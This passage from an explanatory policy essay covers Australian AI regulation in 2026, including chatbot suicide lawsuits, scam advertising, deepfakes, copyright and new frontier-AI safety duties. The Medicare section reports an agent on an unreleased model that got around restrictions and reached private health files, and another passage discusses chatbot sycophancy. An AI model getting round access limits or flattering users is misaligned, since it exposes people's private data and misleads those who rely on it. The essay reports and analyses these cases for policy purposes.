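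The lawyers' argument about long conversations is stronger. If a chatbot must never leave a conversation about suicide, it has to stay safe throughout. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's own results show that GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 per cent when they tested it over several turns. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in the week of the lawsuit that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. The lawyers also allege that the company cut months of safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

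OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers in between. A court will have to decide what difference those answers made.

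That decision is probably a long way off. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with a dozen others against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the families. On 1 December the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

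The Raines are suing under general laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices. If they win, existing law will have covered a harm that Walsh considers new, although in California and years after Adam's death. The case is better evidence against self-regulation. OpenAI wrote the rules on how ChatGPT should talk to suicidal people, rewrote them twice and itself decided how much testing was enough. The guardrails that Australia dropped would have made testing and risk management legal duties, though nobody can know whether they would have caught this failure.

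### OpenAI's figures and agreeable chatbots

Walsh said that 1.2 million people a week send ChatGPT messages with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users sent such messages. The same calculation gives 560,000 people a week who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million who seemed to be growing unhealthily attached to the chatbot. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. It also said that its latest model gave the desired response in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

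These numbers measure how many people in distress turn to ChatGPT, not how many it harms or helps. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are thinking about suicide, since surveys regularly find that a few per cent of adults seriously consider it in a given year. Walsh also used the figures to support his claim that OpenAI knew about these conversations before Adam died and should have strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI published the figures six months after the death, so they can't show what it knew earlier. Their publication still shows how much the public depends on the company's goodwill, because no Australian law required OpenAI to count these conversations or let anybody check the count.

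Some of those users are Australian. Walsh said they or their relatives write to him about chatbots that confirm wild theories and tell people they have "cracked the code". He blamed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, and argued that companies would earn less from chatbots that challenged people or kept conversations short.

Chatbots do tend to flatter users, but Walsh's word "designed" may overstate the intent. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A company can thus produce a sycophantic chatbot without intending to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update flattered users too much, and said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Self-regulation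 worked in that case, but only after the update had reached the public and users had complained.

### Meta, Google and X

Walsh's evidence against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, came from internal documents that Reuters revealed in November 2025. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or US$16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Walsh asked his audience to imagine that a tenth of the stock at The Good Guys, an Australian appliance chain, was counterfeit or illegal. He said people would expect the authorities to close the shops "by the weekend".

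Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give a corrected figure. Walsh said that Meta earns about as much from scam advertisements in Australia as criminals do from cocaine. The projection covered Meta's worldwide revenue, so any Australian figure is an extrapolation.

Other details in the Reuters report support Walsh's case more strongly than the headline number does. Meta generally banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95 per cent likelihood of fraud, and it charged other suspected advertisers higher rates as a deterrent. Its staff expected fines of up to US$1 billion. They also estimated that the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in US$3.5 billion every six months, so Meta could treat fines on that scale as a cost of doing business.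 Meta disputed this reading and said that it fights scams aggressively.

The documents are weaker evidence about AI, because the 10 per cent includes all scams, whether or not the scammers used AI. Australia's Parliament had also already passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, a new law about scams rather than AI. It lets the government require banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to prevent and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed $50 million.

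Walsh accused Google of drawing readers away from news websites with AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Americans clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits when they saw an AI summary and on 15 per cent when they didn't. Google disputed Pew's methods and said that the traffic it sent to websites was broadly stable. Walsh also said that the "nudify" software on Elon Musk's X was "weaponising the abuse of women". The month before, users had got X's chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress real women in photographs. X restricted the tool after several governments threatened to act, which suggests that a company may act sooner under the threat of law than it would on its own.

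### Copyright

According to UNSW, Walsh said it was theft to train AI on copyrighted books, music and journalism without consent or payment. His own books were among the works used. AI companies' main defence in American courts is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission if, for example, the result serves a sufficiently different purpose.

Australia has no such general doctrine, only narrower exceptions, so here the industry wanted a new law. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, had used his own Press Club address in July 2025 to ask for an exception that would let companies train AI on copyrighted work. Walsh was defending existing law, and the government, which had already ruled one out in October 2025, agreed with him. But companies train most large models overseas, where Australian copyright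 law doesn't apply, and authors often cannot find out whether a model learned from their books. An AI-specific duty like the EU's, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, would help authors find out.

### From harm to new law

In December, Walsh had not named a harm that existing law would not cover. At the Press Club he gave one, deepfake nudes, and said Australia "had to pass new laws" to make it a crime to distribute them. There had been a gap in the law, because Parliament wrote the older federal offence with real images in mind and it was unclear whether it covered fabricated ones. An amendment in 2024 made it a crime to share sexual images of adults without their consent, however the images were made, with a maximum sentence of six years.

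But a supporter of the National AI Plan could use the same example, because this is how the government said its approach would work. Parliament found a gap and closed it with a short amendment, without defining AI, setting up a regulator or placing duties on developers.

The amendment punishes the person who shares an image but does nothing about the company that supplies the software. In September 2025 the government promised a further law to restrict access to nudify apps, so one product had already led to two rounds of legislation. Walsh could fairly argue that amendments like these arrive only after people have been hurt, and that a general duty to assess risks before release might have stopped such apps earlier. But such a duty would do little about an anonymous overseas developer who ignores Australian law.

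The social media comparison can also support either side. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to $49.5 million. Walsh called the ban "a real success", and it shows that Australia can impose strict rules on foreign technology companies without losing their services. By mid-January the platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures compliance, and eleven weeks was too short to tell whether children were better off. The ban, too, amended an existing law, the Online Safety Act. Under the same Act, codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion chatbots to protect children from sexual and self-harm material.

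American prosecutors later drew the same comparison in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and many of their claims resemble the claims about teenagers and social media that Meta settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Two legal scholars, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), gave a better reason than Walsh's to doubt existing law in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point*, their 6 March response to his speech. They accepted that general laws can apply to AI but thought them hard to use. It is difficult to prove who is liable because AI systems are complex and act partly on their own, and people often cannot tell why a system did what it did. Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. The government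 had known about these problems for years and had not dealt with them systematically.

Bello y Villarino and Fraser also doubted that existing agencies could do what the plan asked of them without more money and far better coordination. Governments in Australia already had at least 21 separate policies on their own use of AI. They were no more impressed by the alternatives, noting that Europe was struggling to implement its rules for high-risk uses and that Australia has little influence over the AI industry. Above all, they wanted predictability, because businesses can plan around strict or light rules but not around guardrails that a government proposes and then abandons.

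This criticism is harder to answer with another amendment. A new offence can cover conduct the law does not yet forbid, but it doesn't help a rejected loan applicant who already has a right against discrimination and cannot see how the software reached its decision. To find out, she needs the records, testing and explanations that the mandatory guardrails would have required.

The government did not change course in response to the speech. A spokesperson for Ayres told Burgess that the AI Safety Institute would advise on gaps in regulation "if and as they emerge". Walsh had argued in the speech that several had already emerged.

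### Public investment

Walsh twice asked what makes Australia special, first about laws and then about investments. He said Canada had invested six times as much in AI as Australia over the past five years, and Singapore fifteen times as much with less than a quarter of the population.

These ratios are hard to check without knowing what he counted. If they compare total spending, Singapore spent two and a half times as much as Canada. That doesn't fit the two countries' best-known commitments, both from 2024, when Canada budgeted C$2.4 billion for AI and Singapore promised a little over S$1 billion across five years. The ratios look more plausible as spending per person, though Australia was well behind on either reading.

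He also wanted Australia to double its spending on research and development from 1.68 per cent of GDP, which he said would bring it into line with other OECD countries. But doubling it would take Australia well past the OECD average of about 2.7 per cent and close to Sweden, one of the two countries AAP named as his models.

The government worried that AI laws would drive investment away, but Walsh saw no conflict between calling for investment and calling for regulation. He accused ministers of both "not investing in the upsides" of AI and not adequately regulating its harms. He argued that Australia would share in the gains only if it had the computing power, data and skilled people at home instead of "in some data centre in Silicon Valley". The investment he wanted was largely public, and strict laws don't drive a government's research budget abroad. But this doesn't answer the worry about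 private investment, because a foreign company can still compare countries' rules when choosing where to build a data centre.

Ministers agreed with much of this. The day before the speech, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, had warned that a hands-off approach would leave Australia to "rent the platforms, import the intelligence, and export the profits". In July 2026 Charlton moved closer to Walsh on regulation, saying that regulation and innovation conflicted less than people might think, because the AI industry could not succeed without public trust, which was low.

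## Parliament's inquiry and the move to mandatory rules, March to December 2026

The government kept to the National AI Plan for several months after Walsh's speech. It released national principles for data centres in March, and the AI Safety Institute became fully operational. But between July and November the government promised binding AI standards, new consumer protections and finally a regulator for frontier AI.

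### The July change of course

Charlton still wanted every agency to handle AI in its own field under existing laws, but by 10 July he also wanted those laws "strengthened where they need to be by new powers and tougher enforcement", according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). Chaney, an independent MP, thought the government was moving too slowly and had published 18 recommendations of her own, though she did not insist on a single AI Act.

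Walsh agreed with her that existing laws would not be enough. He thought passing the new protections mattered more than whether Parliament put them in one AI Act or several statutes. This brought him closer to Charlton, since both now accepted some new law and differed mainly over how much Australia needed and how soon.

If Parliament spread the duties over several statutes, a rejected loan applicant would have to go to a financial regulator, while the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot would have to go to an online safety regulator. Each agency would also need its own AI experts. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser doubted that the agencies had the money or coordination for that.

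On 15 July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese (2026), announced a single national set of AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. The standards would be backed by legislation, which the law firm Baker McKenzie expected in early 2027. The firmest and most detailed plans for mandatory rules concerned data centres and had little to do with how chatbots treat their users. Data centre operators would have to underwrite new power supplies, add more electricity to the grid than they took from it, and pay for any extra water infrastructure they needed. The standards would also protect copyright and guide the responsible use of AI, but the government had yet to work out most of their content.

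Albanese's arguments had nevertheless come to resemble Walsh's. Albanese compared AI with social media and asked his audience to "imagine if the world had acted a decade ago". Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* reported that he also said artists must control whether companies train AI on their work, and at what price, and that "anything less is theft". Walsh had made the same comparison and used the word "theft" in February.

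That doesn't mean Walsh changed his mind. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, gave a more political explanation. Some in the Labor Party wanted to minimise regulation and offer legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, while others wanted much tighter control. The states were competing for investment, and the technology industry complained that policy was incoherent. Albanese stepped in to settle the argument just before the party's national conference. The Medicare incident, which later drove the safety rules, cannot explain the July speech because the government did not yet know about it.

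Albanese also set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the office's tasks are to design and legislate the standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia". It therefore has to write rules for an industry it is also helping to attract. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University told Scimex that the government's aims for AI conflicted, and speculated that investment was the main motive. He noted that Anthropic had made investing in Australian data centres conditional on a copyright exemption for AI training. But Albanese refused that exemption in the same speech.

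Other academics were pleased to see one body take charge, though Vitomir Kovanović of Adelaide University thought the announcement was "about three years late". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney wanted the office to have real expertise and enforceable requirements. She warned that policy written for chatbots would not be ready for AI agents, which can plan and act on their own, and the government learned of an example two months later.

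### The consumer safety priorities

On 20 July, Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, turned to the everyday harms that the speech had mostly left out. The six ministers listed five areas of work:

- a digital duty of care, which would make companies design their products to be safe and deal with potential harm in advance
- a second round of privacy reforms
- safer use of AI at work
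- a review of whether consumer law can handle surveillance pricing, where a retailer uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer, and AI agents that shop on people's behalf
- rules for automated decisions by federal agencies

The duty of care would make the biggest change. Under the Online Safety Act's complaints system, the regulator typically acts after a user has seen and reported harmful material. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* explains that a company with a duty of care would have to assess and reduce the risks beforehand. Walsh made a similar point when he compared AI with medicines. The government first promised this duty in November 2024, but in July 2026 Chaney was still pressing it to move faster.

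The government was more cautious on consumer law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* cites a Treasury review which found that buyers of AI products already have the same protections as buyers of other goods, and that only minor points need clarifying. This finding does not address Bello y Villarino and Fraser's objection that such general rights are hard to use against AI.

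### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an online portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was still training. While looking for health statistics, the agent got around restrictions and reached a part of the site that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

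OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the breach until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day. Albanese made the incident public later that month at the United Nations in New York. On 29 September OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response, and explained that the internal model did not have all the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government was also slow. A law that makes companies report incidents is of little use if officials are slow to act on the reports.

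This is a better example of a new harm than the deepfakes Walsh had cited in February. Accessing restricted data without permission is already a crime in Australia, but only if a person intends to access it and knows they are unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI told the agent to enter the portal, prosecutors would struggle to find such a person. Australia's data breach reporting rules mostly apply to the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed.

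The incident also exposes a weakness in rules that apply only to products. Nobody in Australia had bought or used this model. The 2024 guardrails dealt mainly with systems that companies supply or deploy, so they might not have covered it. Nearly all of Walsh's own examples had been products already on the market.

### The committee and Walsh's evidence

Parliament already had a committee that could ask OpenAI about the breach. Both Houses had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, opposition politicians Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for what they called the Opposition's initiative.

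Parliament asked the committee to consider productivity, barriers to using AI, jobs and skills, and Australia's ability to develop its own AI. The committee also had to judge whether existing laws dealt adequately with copyright, national security, consumer protection, deepfakes and cyber security. It had just over three months, until 30 November, to report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat of the breach. Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) that the company conceded its first responses "fell short".

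In The Guardian the next day, Walsh called it "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. A week later, Darcie Newland asked in *AI Select Committee*, an opinion article in The Point, whether the inquiry was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch".

The committee sent the government a letter of recommendations, and one senator raised concerns about political interference after the government was accused of vetting the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

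Walsh gave evidence on 21 October. Jonathon Duniam, a Liberal senator from Tasmania and the committee's deputy chair, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the tough questions before the American AI executives appeared. Brookes reported that the two men bickered over it.

Duniam's point about timing was reasonable, because questions that arrive after a witness has left are no use to the committee. But the committee was responsible for preparing for the witness, and Walsh was entitled to criticise how it had done so. The quarrel also distracted from a larger problem. Even with excellent questions, the committee would have had to take many of Kwon's answers on trust, because politicians at a hearing cannot test a company's models or examine its training records. Only technical experts with a legal right of access could do that, and within three weeks the government promised such access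 to independent evaluators.

### The November safeguards

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. A new regulator will enforce them and will be able to impose significant penalties. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties. Companies will have to:

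1. keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models
3. notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of their models
5. publish and maintain frameworks for safety, security and risk management
6. adapt as the rules change with the technology

The first and third duties respond to the Medicare incident. Security controls would apply while a company is training a model, and the company could no longer wait three months to report a breach. The fourth duty goes further, because it would let someone other than the developer judge whether a model is safe. The defence minister, Richard Marles, also argued for independent assessment of AI models.

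The government released the findings of a rapid review on the same day. It had commissioned the review in September to examine how Australia deals with AI cyber breaches, and it accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation was to consider making companies report cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, in which an AI system does something its developer did not intend. The review also raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. By accepting these recommendations, the government promised only to consider the measures, although Albanese separately committed to incident reporting.

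If the reporting duty is worded to cover only cybersecurity, a company would not have to report an agent that deceived its developers without breaking into any system. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the duty more broadly, as covering incidents involving a company's systems.

None of this is law yet. Parliament still has to pass the legislation that creates the regulator, although some news reports said Australia had already established it. The government has promised to introduce an AI standards law in early 2027, and plans to include the six duties in it alongside the rules on data centres and copyright. The law will have to define a frontier AI company, set the penalties and set a deadline for reporting incidents. Combining the three subjects could delay the safety rules, because copyright is the most bitterly contested of the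 three.

The EU has imposed similar duties on developers of the most powerful models since August 2025, and California has had a law on frontier AI since January 2026, so Albanese's description of Australia as "a first mover" is somewhat exaggerated. Australia would still be early among middle-sized countries, and the duty to report incidents to the Australian government is useful whatever other countries do.

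OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the law. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted companies to train models in Australia and named the country's copyright licensing arrangements as the main barrier. A regulator does have more power over a company with staff and computers in the country, but OpenAI is already involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, and frontier companies also have Australian customers to lose.

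### The scheme and Walsh's demands

Neither So's report nor the one in The Straits Times quotes a reaction from Walsh to the November announcement. The scheme includes much of what he had earlier asked for on frontier AI, but much less on the harms he spent most of his Press Club speech describing.

Walsh wanted new laws and an end to self-regulation. The proposed law would provide both for frontier companies, because independent evaluators could disagree with a company about its model and a regulator could penalise the company for breaking the rules. The law's six duties would require AI companies to let others evaluate their models but, unlike the drug regulation Walsh held up as an example, would not make a model's release depend on the result.

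The scheme is less certain to help with chatbots that harm vulnerable people. A regulator could treat encouragement of suicide as a "major risk" from a model, or it could reserve that phrase for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many companion chatbots come from small firms that build on another company's model and would probably not count as frontier companies. The digital duty of care suits this problem better, because a firm would have to consider how its product could affect a lonely teenager before launching it. Sycophancy would still be difficult to address, since a regulator would have to decide when an agreeable chatbot becomes dangerous.

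Scams and deepfakes also mostly fall outside the scheme, because scammers don't need a frontier model and the makers of "nudify" apps are often small developers. For these harms Australia still relies on the Scams Prevention Framework, the 2024 offence of sharing sexual deepfakes and the enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act. The duty of care could add to these measures by making platforms look for such material before anyone complains.

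The six duties do not include Walsh's oldest demand, that machines should identify themselves, although it was in the guardrails that the government dropped. They also do not include a right to challenge an automated decision. The July priorities included a promise of rules on automated decisions, but only for federal agencies. Those rules would help a welfare recipient but not someone whose bank used software to refuse a loan. The bank's customer will have to rely on the Privacy Act's new disclosure rules, which start this month and give no general right to contest the refusal.

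Albanese has promised almost exactly what Walsh asked for on copyright, but most training happens overseas, which is still a problem. Parliament could get around this by setting conditions for selling a model in Australia, wherever the company trained it, but that would be a much bolder step than refusing an exemption. Copyright may not help with Google's search summaries either, because it protects the wording of a news report, not its facts.

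Walsh also wanted independent advice, but the Office of AI is part of the Prime Minister's department, so it does not replace the advisory body of independent experts that the government cancelled. He had asked for more public money for research, computing power and skills, while the office's investment work focuses largely on private data centres. Walsh and Arabia both want more AI development in Australia, but she sees the copyright rules as an obstacle to it and he wants the government to enforce them.
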